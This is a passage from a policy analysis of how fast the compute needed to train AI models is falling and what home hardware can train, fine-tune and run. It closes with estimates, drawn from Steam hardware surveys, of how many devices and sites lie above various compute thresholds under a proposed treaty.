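### Progress on small models

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest running since 2024, offers more direct evidence about small machines. Contestants race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy on eight H100s. The organisers publish the method and training time of every record. The training text stays the same, so the records measure only algorithms and engineering.

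*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimated the FLOP used for each record and found that it fell almost as fast as the training time. The compute needed fell by about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026, including progress made before the contest began. Adding rough estimates of the benefit of better data raises this to about 2.2× a year.

The speedrun may overstate general progress, because some of the winning tricks work only at one model size or only for this contest. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some are unlikely to work in larger models. This matters less for home computers, where the methods need to work on small models. Contestants' methods produced similar or slightly smaller gains when applied to a model about twelve times larger.

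In a broader experiment for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained a model with every combination of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of only 1.57 a year, partly because the combined saving was smaller than the product of the two.

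| Study | Training compute (FLOP) | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 10¹⁶ | 2012–2023 | About 1.3× |
| Gundlach, speedrun | About 10¹⁸ | 2019–2026 | 1.6×; about 2.2× with better data |
| Patel and Han | 10¹⁹ | 2019–2025 | 1.6×, including better data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.3 × 10²², extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |

Karpathy's nanochat, an imitation of GPT-2, fits this pattern. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a fall of roughly 600×. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for perhaps 6×, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5×, better learning algorithms for 5× and better data for 8×. By his estimates, better algorithms and data together cut the FLOP needed for training by 40× in seven years, or about 1.7× a year.

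Data may therefore matter more than algorithms. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), but adds that new designs and training methods had recently begun to contribute more. Developers once used whatever text they could collect from the web, but now they filter it carefully, pay experts to write more and have existing models generate examples. Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps small models most, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from a mixture of good and bad text. If so, better data could offset some of the advantage large developers gain from scale-dependent algorithms.

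Gundlach is less convinced that the data itself improved so much. GPT-2's developers probably trained it on the same text many times, and would have done better with more text and fewer repetitions. Gundlach estimates that the same amount of better text would have reduced the compute needed by only 2× to 4×.

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is probably the largest factor that these small experiments leave out. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and most estimates of catch-up progress also exclude the stronger model's training. This is the right measure for the owner of a home computer, because someone else has already trained the stronger model.

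The evidence therefore supports at least two rates of decline in the compute needed. A reasonable central estimate is 10× a year for a developer who can learn from a stronger model that already has the capability, though this could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. The small-scale experiments suggest about 2× a year for a developer who has to train from scratch without such help.

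### Would the fall continue under a ban?

If a ban began before anyone had built the forbidden model, home developers would have no such model to distil, so the slower rate would be the better guide. If the ban came too late, or someone leaked the model's weights, they could distil the model and the faster rate would apply. In either case, they could still distil today's open-weight models to reproduce what those models can already do.

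A ban would also limit experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that scale-dependent improvements can look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers without large clusters might miss them. They conclude that limits on compute could considerably slow algorithmic progress. Barnett's finding suggests that limits would have a smaller effect, since eight H100s would have been enough for about half of 36 innovations, including the transformer, the best example of a scale-dependent improvement.

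The speedrun is a useful test of research under such a cap, because contestants must set their records on exactly eight H100s. They have kept finding improvements, and Gundlach reports that progress has recently sped up. Contestants can borrow ideas from companies with far more compute, and a ban might cut off that source. But home training needs only improvements that work at small scale, so a research ban would have to prevent small-scale research like this directly.

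Progress in data might slow sooner. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much careful selection can improve a fixed archive. Leading AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on new data, and would have less reason to do so if they could not train larger models. Model-generated data might compensate, but Patel and Han did not test how well it works.

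AI systems could replace some of the missing researchers, and Barnett warns that this would make restrictions on people far less effective. Selecting better data may be especially easy to automate, because an AI system can train small models on different selections and compare the results.

In mid-2026, AI agents still struggled to improve training methods by themselves. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had agents try to improve the NanoGPT code. The agents achieved little in preliminary runs that cost more than $10,000. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement takes about $2,500 worth of human researchers' labour.

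These runs measure what AI can do without people. They are weaker evidence of how much AI speeds up a skilled researcher, and such results soon go out of date. A government planning a decades-long ban could not safely assume that algorithmic research would remain this hard to automate.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher and Shah each published a forecast of catch-up progress, starting from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. This Chinese model, released on 29 September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on Artificial Analysis' index. Scher and Shah each predicted the least training compute with which any model would have reached 65 points a year later.

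| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | Implied yearly fall | 80% range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 20× | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 13× | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ |

Nobody can settle the forecasts as stated, because Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of the tests in its index. By April 2026 the DeepSeek model scored only 32.9, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis' scores. The index then changed again, and Raschka was using version 5.0 by November.

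Comparing models on the same version avoids this problem. Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 16 April 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*), and it scored 43.5 that month, well above DeepSeek's score (Design for Online, *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, 2026). A closely related Alibaba model released in February had already matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on Epoch AI's index, where both score 144 (Epoch AI, *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*; Epoch AI, *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*).

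Whether the forecasts were right depends on how much compute Alibaba used to train the Qwen model, which has to be inferred. Training takes roughly six FLOP per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and the model uses 3 billion of its parameters at a time. Its training compute would therefore match Scher's central forecast if Alibaba trained it on about 11 trillion tokens, and Shah's if Alibaba used about 17 trillion.

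Alibaba probably used more than that. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier model of almost the same size, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP by Scher's estimate. If the new model took as much, it needed about a fifth of DeepSeek's compute less than seven months later, a fall equivalent to 18× a year. That amount of compute lies within both forecasters' ranges, and a model trained with less may have reached the same level by September. The fall over the full year would be as small as threefold only if Alibaba had used about 70 trillion tokens and no other developer had reached the same level with less compute. The forecasts therefore look roughly right, although, as with all such estimates, a small model may match a large one on benchmarks but not elsewhere.

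### An experiment that could settle the rate

Better statistics are unlikely to resolve the disagreement, because developers improve their algorithms, data and compute at the same time and publish little about any of them. Ho and Whitfill called for experiments in a November 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Patel and Han suggest repeating their own experiments at larger scales, which would show whether algorithms or data depend more on scale.

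To answer the question about home computers, researchers could train models with each year's best public methods and data, using several amounts of compute from 10¹⁹ to at least 10²² FLOP. They would train each model twice, with and without a stronger model's outputs, and include post-training. They would then test the models on new tasks that no developer could have trained for. The results would show how fast the compute requirement falls at each scale, and how much of that fall depends on having a stronger model to copy.

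A training run of 10²² FLOP takes about 9,400 hours on one H100 at 30% of full speed, and costs about $32,000 at the 2024 rental price that Gundlach cites. Repeating Patel and Han's full grid of 49 combinations at this size would cost about $1.6 million, or twice that with both versions of each run. These totals exclude post-training and the smaller runs needed to tune each method. Gundlach and colleagues lacked the compute for larger experiments, but a government considering a treaty could easily afford to repeat the grid at this size.

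## What phones, laptops and small clusters can train, fine-tune and run

How long a ban can stay confined to data centres depends on what small machines can do and how fast computing requirements fall. In late 2026 a gaming PC would still need centuries for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it could fine-tune a mid-sized model in a few hours and run models roughly as good as the best from a year earlier.

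### Training

At 40% of its full 16-bit speed, one H100 delivers about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year. The 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty allows outside monitored sites would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia rates the GeForce RTX 5090, the top gaming card in its 2025 range, at 209.5 trillion FLOP per second, about a fifth of an H100's speed. The same specification includes figures up to 16 times higher, but they apply to 4-bit numbers and to networks in which many weights are zero, and most training can't use them.

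| Machine | FLOP in a year at 40% of full speed | Years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2.0 × 10²³ | 5 |
| Four RTX 4090 gaming cards | 8.3 × 10²¹ | 120 |
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 380 |
| Laptop with an RTX 5090 | 1.1 to 1.4 × 10²¹ | 700 to 900 |
| Phone (assumed speed) | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 32,000 |

Based on the figures in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List*, the laptop version of the RTX 5090 runs at 42% to 54% of the desktop card's speed, depending on how much power it draws. The phone row assumes a trillion FLOP per second for a whole year, which is generous for a device without a fan.

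For the RTX 5090 and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, C/D in the crossing-time formula is about 380. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year and the hardware never improves, T is ln(380)/ln(3), or 5.4 years. But Nvidia's top gaming card nearly tripled in speed between September 2020 and January 2025, a gain of about 1.28× a year. The table gives T in years with and without that gain, for runs of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put GPT-5 somewhat below 10²⁶ FLOP and Grok 4 at about five times that figure.

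| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10²⁴ FLOP, today's card | 10²⁴ FLOP, improving cards | 10²⁶ FLOP, today's card | 10²⁶ FLOP, improving cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 12.6 | 8.3 | 22.4 | 14.7 |
| 2× | 8.6 | 6.3 | 15.2 | 11.2 |
| 3× | 5.4 | 4.4 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 10× | 2.6 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 60× | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Training that starts on any of these dates would still take a year. The 2× row is the best guide for a home developer who has to train from scratch, and the 10× row is the best guide for one who can learn from a stronger model. Better hardware matters most when algorithms improve slowly. It brings the 10²⁴ date forward by more than four years at 1.6×, but by only three months at 10×.

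A laptop with half the desktop card's speed would reach the same point one year after the card at 2× per year, and about seven months after it at 3×. The phone would trail the card by more than six years at 2× and four years at 3×, even if it had enough memory.

These dates are for amounts of compute, and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. If it needs ten times as much as a regulator assumes, the crossing comes 3.3 years later at 2× per year and one year later at 10× per year. If it needs a tenth as much, the crossing comes earlier by the same amounts.

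The assumption of 40% may be too cautious for gaming cards. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes training software that does most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which recent cards process faster. With it, one RTX 4090 trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 2,000 tokens per second, or about 168 trillion FLOP per second. That is twice the speed the tables assume for the newer RTX 5090. At 2× a year, doubling the speed brings every crossing forward by a year. Four of these cards in one workstation were 3.9 times as fast as one, so linking a few cards loses little speed.

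Schultheis and Alistarh estimate that this workstation could train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens in about five weeks. That run would take roughly 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. In six months, the same four cards would pass 10²² FLOP, the level above which MIRI's treaty requires approval. A determined hobbyist could therefore break the treaty's approval rule at home, but not its ban.

### When memory runs out before speed

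*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum memory for ordinary training at 12 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its next adjustment and eight for a running record of past adjustments. With today's methods, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP that follows the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter would produce a model of about 90 billion parameters. Training it would take about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, and an RTX 5090 has 32.

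Software can make up for much of this gap. Yuan and colleagues keep the whole model in the computer's ordinary memory and send it to the graphics card one layer at a time, so the card never holds more than a small part of it. The card does its calculations and discards the layer while the next one arrives. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how the model should be adjusted, and the main processor makes the adjustments. The system ran 31% slower when it didn't load the next layer in advance.

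In one test, an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 gigabytes of its own memory, trained a model with 14 billion parameters this way. The computer used 104 gigabytes of ordinary memory, less than the 12-byte rule implies. But the card processed only 341 tokens per second, or about 11 billion a year. A model of that size would need to process about 12 trillion tokens to use 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take this card over a thousand years.

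The memory limit therefore moves from the graphics card to the rest of the computer. *Horizon-LM* (2026) reaches the same conclusion after training a 120-billion-parameter model on a single data-centre GPU, in a machine with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. Few homes have a comparable machine. Schultheis and Alistarh needed about 54 gigabytes to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which they considered the limit of a high-end gaming PC.

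Memory may still not delay the crossing much. By the time one card can do the training in a year, better methods will have cut the compute required to about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of nearly 5 billion parameters, which needs about 56 gigabytes of memory to train. An ability that depends on storing many facts would be an exception, because a model with that ability may have to stay large however well its developers train it. Memory would then be the tighter limit, since it has grown much more slowly than speed. Nvidia's top gaming card gained only a third more memory between 2020 and 2025.

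### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning every weight of a model takes as much memory as training it, but much less time. The table shows how long various machines would take to process 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 long novels. The RTX 3090's speed comes from Yuan and colleagues, and the other speeds come from Schultheis and Alistarh.

| Machine | Largest model tested (parameters) | Tokens per second | Time for 10 million tokens |
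|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card (16 GB) | 7 billion | 1,400 | 2 hours |
| RTX 3090 (24 GB) | 14 billion | 341 | 8 hours |
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 14 billion | 2,000 | 1.4 hours |
| Four RTX 4090s (96 GB) | 32 billion | 3,400 | 50 minutes |
| DGX Spark, a small desktop computer (128 GB) | 7 billion | 2,400 | 1.2 hours |

Developers can save memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. The frozen weights need no adjustments or running record, and can be stored at about half a byte each. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 17 gigabytes this way, which leaves some room on a 24-gigabyte card for the rest of the work. On a phone, a model with 4 billion parameters would take up a little over 2 gigabytes. At the trillion FLOP per second assumed above, training on 10 million tokens would take the phone about three days.

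The gain from a few hours of fine-tuning depends on the starting model. Schultheis and Alistarh fine-tuned two models on school mathematics problems. Llama 2 7B solved 6% of the test problems beforehand, without worked examples to imitate, and about 37% afterwards. Qwen2.5-14B, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, solved 84% both before and after when given five worked examples. In a larger experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 33% to 89% after training on about 276,500 problems. That result probably overstates the gain, because the training and test problems came from the same collection, which contains many variations of the same original problems.

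These jobs take very little compute. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a millionth of 10²⁴ FLOP. Teaching a model a difficult new ability could take far more. If it took 1% of the original compute, fine-tuning a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy an RTX 5090 for almost four years today. If the requirement halved every year, it would take one year by late 2028. No one knows where a dangerous ability would fall between these extremes, and the answer would change with every new open-weight model that a developer could start from.

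### Running models

In 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming card with the best models overall. The card was at first an RTX 4090 and later an RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to each group and measured the average distance between the lines.

| Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 |
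| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 |

The first three results are not independent, because Artificial Analysis' index includes the other two tests. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer. The delay was longest for users' preferences, the only measure that did not use a fixed set of questions.

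Evidence from 2026 points to a similar delay. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5's medium setting, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Compressed versions of Qwen3.5 27B run on a MacBook. The model did better than GPT-5 at tasks that require tools, but much worse on a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones, scoring −42 against GPT-5's −10. A much larger Qwen3.5 model scored −30, so size seems to help a model store facts.

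The delay appears somewhat longer on Epoch AI's own index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, scores 144.9. The frontier had reached that level about 11 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's record of leading scores. Open-weight models of any size were then about four months behind, so fitting a model onto a home graphics card added roughly seven months. However, the margin of error spans about ten points, or about nine months of progress at the frontier.

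Laptops with a lot of memory can run larger models. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tested local models on chat and reasoning questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, running on an Apple M4 Max, a laptop and desktop chip, answered about 72% correctly. Choosing the best local model for each question raised this to 88.7%, but a real user wouldn't always know which to choose.

Models that can run on phones are further behind, though by how much depends on the test. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, released in August 2025, would take up a little over 2 gigabytes after compression. In Epoch AI's data it scores 61% on GPQA-Diamond, which the leading models had reached 11 months earlier. On MMLU-Pro it scores 52%, below the 70% that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had scored more than 17 months earlier. By 2026 the small versions of Google's Gemma 4 could reason and use software tools on a phone without a network connection.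 The blog post *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4* describes their reasoning and programming results as frontier-level by the standards of two years earlier.

### How larger models fit into small devices

Epoch AI's calculation for the RTX 5090 shows how much memory quantization saves. At two bytes per parameter, 40 billion parameters would take 80 gigabytes. Quantized to 4 bits, they take about 0.54 bytes each, or 22 gigabytes in total. The text the model is working on takes about 7 gigabytes more and other software about 2, which nearly fills the card's memory. Storing the weights even less precisely would make room for a larger model but usually makes its answers worse.

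Quantization also makes a model faster, because the graphics card has to read every weight the model uses from memory for each token, and smaller weights take less time to read. The RTX 5090 can read 1,792 gigabytes per second. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 15 gigabytes, so the card can generate at most about 120 tokens per second for a single user. It can serve several users at once with little loss of speed, because it can read each weight once and use it for all of them.

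Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses 3 billion at a time, so the same card could in theory generate text about nine times as fast as with the 27-billion-parameter model. The card still needs enough memory for all 35 billion, because the model may use different parameters for the next token. The sparse model is also less capable, scoring 37 on Artificial Analysis' index against 42 for the 27-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

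Sparse models can also run, slowly, on a device with far too little memory to hold them, if most of the weights stay on its disk. *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4* reports that a model with a trillion parameters can run this way on a Mac with 96 gigabytes of memory. If the model uses 32 billion parameters per token, as Moonshot's original Kimi K2 does, the computer might have to read about 17 gigabytes from disk for each token. Fast disks read 5 to 14 gigabytes per second, so in the worst case each token would take one to three seconds. At that rate, a 20,000-token answer would take at least seven hours, which is too slow for conversation but might be acceptable to someone who badly wanted one answer.

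### Reasoning at run time as a substitute for training

Legal thresholds don't count the compute a model uses to reason or make repeated attempts, which can make up for some missing training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason or try repeatedly. These numbers are illustrative and untested. If they were right, a single RTX 5090 could train such a model about 9 years from now instead of 15, assuming the training compute needed halves every year and hardware doesn't improve.

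The measured benefits of reasoning are smaller. Qwen3.5 27B scores 42 on Artificial Analysis' index with reasoning and 37 without, but reasoning increases the text it writes to complete the index from 25 million tokens to 98 million. At 100 tokens per second, a home graphics card answering one question at a time would need 11 days instead of three. Google's Gemma 4 31B gains seven points from reasoning and writes 5.5 times as much text.

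Reasoning also takes up memory, because the model must keep its earlier steps available. Epoch AI estimates that an output of 20,000 tokens raises the memory needed for working text from 7 to about 15 gigabytes. An RTX 5090 would then have room for about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. Extra reasoning also cannot supply facts that a model never stored, and Artificial Analysis found that it did not close the gap in factual knowledge between small and large models.

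The extra time is a weak barrier to designing a single weapon, because someone who needs only a few answers can wait for them. It matters more for activities that need constant or rapid output, such as running thousands of fake accounts or attacking a network whose defenders respond quickly.

Better methods reduce the cost of running models, but only for a fixed level of ability. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between 2024 and 2025, partly because of better algorithms. Over the same period, the total price of running new models on the benchmarks stayed level or rose, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A home computer can therefore match the previous year's abilities more cheaply each year, but the newest models may still run slowly on it even when they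 fit.

### What to measure

Running models is the first of these abilities to reach homes, and regulators can't expect much warning before the next one does. Ansari judges that 15 of 20 methods for monitoring or controlling how people run models are based on technology that commercial providers already use. Most of them depend on a provider, so they don't cover downloaded models.

The most useful warning would be the delay between when any model first completes a given dangerous task and when one first does so on a standard home device. The test should fix the device's memory, at 32 gigabytes for instance, and the time allowed, perhaps a day. A time limit would show how much of the gap longer reasoning can close. Researchers would have to test the compressed version of each model that fits on the device, and keep the tasks private so that developers couldn't train for them.

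Current measures only partly show which AI models a consumer device can run. *Intelligence per Watt* divides a model's accuracy by the power it draws, and that ratio rose more than fivefold between 2023 and 2025. But the ratio also rises when a chip uses less electricity, which does not help its owner run a more capable model. Counting FLOP per second misses the effects of memory. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6×. Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index accounts for memory and communication between chips. A version for consumer devices would show which of them could run a given model fast enough to be useful.

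Fine-tuning and training need separate measures. For fine-tuning, researchers could record how many hours one gaming card takes to raise the best open-weight model to a set score on a harmless task of similar difficulty. For training, they could run a yearly contest like the NanoGPT speedrun on one gaming card, with a limit on ordinary memory.

In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called this conservative. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking when it was released in June 2026, so his prediction implies that models running on home graphics cards will trail the frontier by about two years in that field. Researchers could measure the actual lag by repeating UK AISI's simulated network attack with models that fit on a gaming card.

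## How many devices, owners and sites lie above each threshold

As a compute threshold is lowered, the number of machines it covers rises fastest near the level of home hardware. Roughly 700 sites worldwide probably hold 10,000 or more H100-equivalents. About 28,000 sites hold more than 16, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. At least 7 million gaming PCs have a tenth of an H100's speed, and over a billion phones can probably run a small language model.

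Nobody has a full count for any of these tiers. In the table, "sampled" marks an estimate made by multiplying a survey share by a number of users, and "inferred" marks one based on sales revenue or an explicit assumption.

| Tier | Devices | Owners | Sites | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 18 million chips | Dozens to hundreds | 700 | Inferred |
| Clusters of 16 to 10,000 | 1 to 3 million chips | Up to 27,000 | 27,000 | Inferred |
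| One to 16, including some workstations | About 1 million chips | Up to 400,000 | 400,000 | Inferred, very uncertain |
| Gaming PCs with a 32 GB card | 0.8 million | Slightly fewer | Slightly fewer | Sampled |
| Gaming PCs with 24 GB | 5 to 11 million | Slightly fewer | Slightly fewer | Sampled |
| Gaming PCs with 16 GB | 9 to 34 million | Slightly fewer | Slightly fewer | Sampled |
| Computers with 32 GB or more of shared memory | 10 to 30 million | Slightly fewer | Slightly fewer | Inferred |
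| Phones able to run a small model | 1.5 billion | Slightly fewer | No fixed site | Inferred |

### AI chips in data centres

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from revenue, prices, company statements and press reports. Nvidia's revenue from computing products, for example, was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, according to Epoch AI. MIRI's figure of half a million dollars for 16 chips implies a price of about $31,000 each, so that revenue would pay for 3.3 million chips. Epoch AI refines this kind of calculation by estimating each chip model's price and share of sales. Most of its 90% ranges run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it.

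Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to January 2026. Computing capacity has since grown 2.6-fold a year. If that rate applies to the whole stock, the total reached about 40 million H100-equivalents in late 2026. There are fewer physical chips than that because newer chips are faster than the H100. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 800,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 equal 2 million H100s. At an average of two H100-equivalents per chip, the world would have about 20 million chips.

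These estimates cover dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and do not subtract retired chips. Actual counts cover far fewer chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, an investor's tally, counts 460,904 H100s and closely related chips in the clusters it tracks, about 3% of Epoch AI's January total.

A few companies own most of this hardware. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Google and Amazon also have chips they designed themselves. But many AI developers rent their computing power, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats use separately from ownership. Inspectors could use a register of owners to find the right building, but not to identify who was training a model there.

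Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett notes, but these vary greatly in size. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The number of smaller sites has to be estimated from assumptions. If sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents hold 90% of the 40 million and average 50,000 each, there are 720 of them. The estimate also assumes that the remaining 4 million are spread equally over four size bands: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000. Small sites would outnumber large ones within each band, so the estimate sets the average site at 2.56 times the band's lower limit. The band from 10 to 100 would then contain 1 million ÷ 25.6, or about 39,000 sites, of which about 23,000 would exceed 16 H100-equivalents. Adding the sites in the larger bands and those above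 10,000 gives the total of 28,000.

That total depends heavily on how much computing power lies outside the largest data centres. If the share is 3% instead of 10%, about 9,000 sites exceed 16 H100-equivalents, rising to about 55,000 if it is 20%.

Numbers for the tier below 16, which would include university departments and small companies, are even less certain. The available sources also tend to miss workstation cards, because Epoch AI tracks dedicated AI chips and the main survey of home hardware covers gamers.

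### From a survey share to a number of machines

That survey comes from Steam, a large online shop for PC games. Each month its owner, Valve, asks a random selection of users for permission to record their hardware. Steam says the survey is anonymous. Valve publishes only percentages, so calculating the number of machines requires an estimate of the number of users.

Valve last announced that number in 2021, when Steam had 132 million monthly users. Carless, in *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?*, worked out a newer figure from a notice published under EU law, which gave 31.1 million monthly users in the EU in the second half of 2025. The EU produced about 15.7% of Steam's traffic, so the worldwide total was roughly:

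31.1 million ÷ 0.157 ≈ 198 million

This assumes that Europeans download as much per person as everyone else. As a check, Carless looked at the number of people logged in at once, which had risen from about 25 million in 2021 to 40 million. That increase implies about 210 million monthly users.

The RTX 5090, the gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, had a 0.41% share in April 2026, according to The FPS Review's *Trends from the April 2026 Steam Hardware Survey*. The number of machines with one was therefore about:

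198 million × 0.0041 ≈ 812,000

More than half of active Steam users played on more than one device in 2025, according to GameDev Reports' *Valve*, so counting users may undercount machines. If users had 1.5 devices on average and the RTX 5090 were equally common among all the devices, 1.2 million devices would have one. The lower figure seems safer, since many second devices are probably laptops or handhelds. Both figures leave out machines that never run Steam, including those bought only for AI work, whose owners would interest a regulator most.

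Carless' method also gives a rough estimate of where the machines are, with 48 million monthly users in China and 39.5 million in the United States, together 44% of the total. A ban on home training enforced only within those two countries would not cover more than half of the world's gaming PCs.

### How far to trust the survey

Random sampling error is probably a minor problem. A share *p* measured on *n* machines has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Valve doesn't publish *n*, but if it were 100,000, the RTX 5090's share would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points, or 80,000 machines in the full Steam population. Changes in who answers the survey, and in how Steam reads their hardware, have caused much larger errors.

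The share of a cheaper card, the RTX 5070, in Steam's hardware survey jumped from 2.87% to 9.42% in February 2026, according to Khan's *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%*. If that were real, Steam users would have acquired 13 million of these cards in a month, but manufacturers shipped only about 11 million desktop graphics cards of all kinds in that whole quarter, judging by figures from the market researcher Jon Peddie. In *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Shows A Spike In 16 GB System RAM*, Khan attributed the jump to the Chinese New Year. The card's share rose again to 5.86% in September, according to Murtaza's *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam* (2026), and was back at 3.68% in November. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* notes that both peaks came with surges in users whose language was Simplified Chinese.

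TechSpot's *Steam survey's top graphics card changes again* explains that one entry in the survey results, "Nvidia graphics device", mostly represents people playing on rented cloud PCs rather than machines in their homes.

The graphics memory figures are the least reliable. The table combines shares from TechRadar, tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* and HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) with Carless' estimate of 198 million users.

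| Survey month | 12 GB | 16 GB | 24 GB | Implied machines with 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | | 6.8% | | 13 million |
| July 2026 | 12.88% | 25.9% | 5.43% | 51 million |
| November 2026 | 20.81% | 17.07% | 2.32% | 34 million |

The increase up to July would mean 38 million more machines with 16 gigabytes in 11 months. Peddie's figures imply that manufacturers shipped about 47 million desktop cards of every size in the year to June, so four in five of those cards would have had to carry 16 gigabytes. Part of the apparent increase probably came from a correction. According to Tom's Hardware, Valve said in February that it had misreported the memory of some cards, and that it would report the graphics processor with the most memory in machines that have several.

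The 16-gigabyte share then fell by more than nine percentage points in November, although the shares of individual cards hardly changed. TechPowerUp suspects a reporting bug. In *Steam Hardware Survey*, Judd (2026) thinks a sampling error or a change in detection is more likely than a real shift.

HotHardware suspects that the July figure included many computers with integrated graphics, which use part of the computer's ordinary memory. Adding up individual cards avoids this problem. Nvidia's RTX 5080 and 5070 Ti and AMD's RX 9070 XT all have 16 gigabytes, and together they make up about 4.7% of machines, or 9 million. That total combines April and November shares. It omits older cards, as well as the RTX 5060 Ti, because Steam doesn't separate its 8- and 16-gigabyte versions. The number of gaming PCs with 16-gigabyte cards therefore probably lies between 9 million and the November figure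 of 34 million.

### Shared-memory computers and phones

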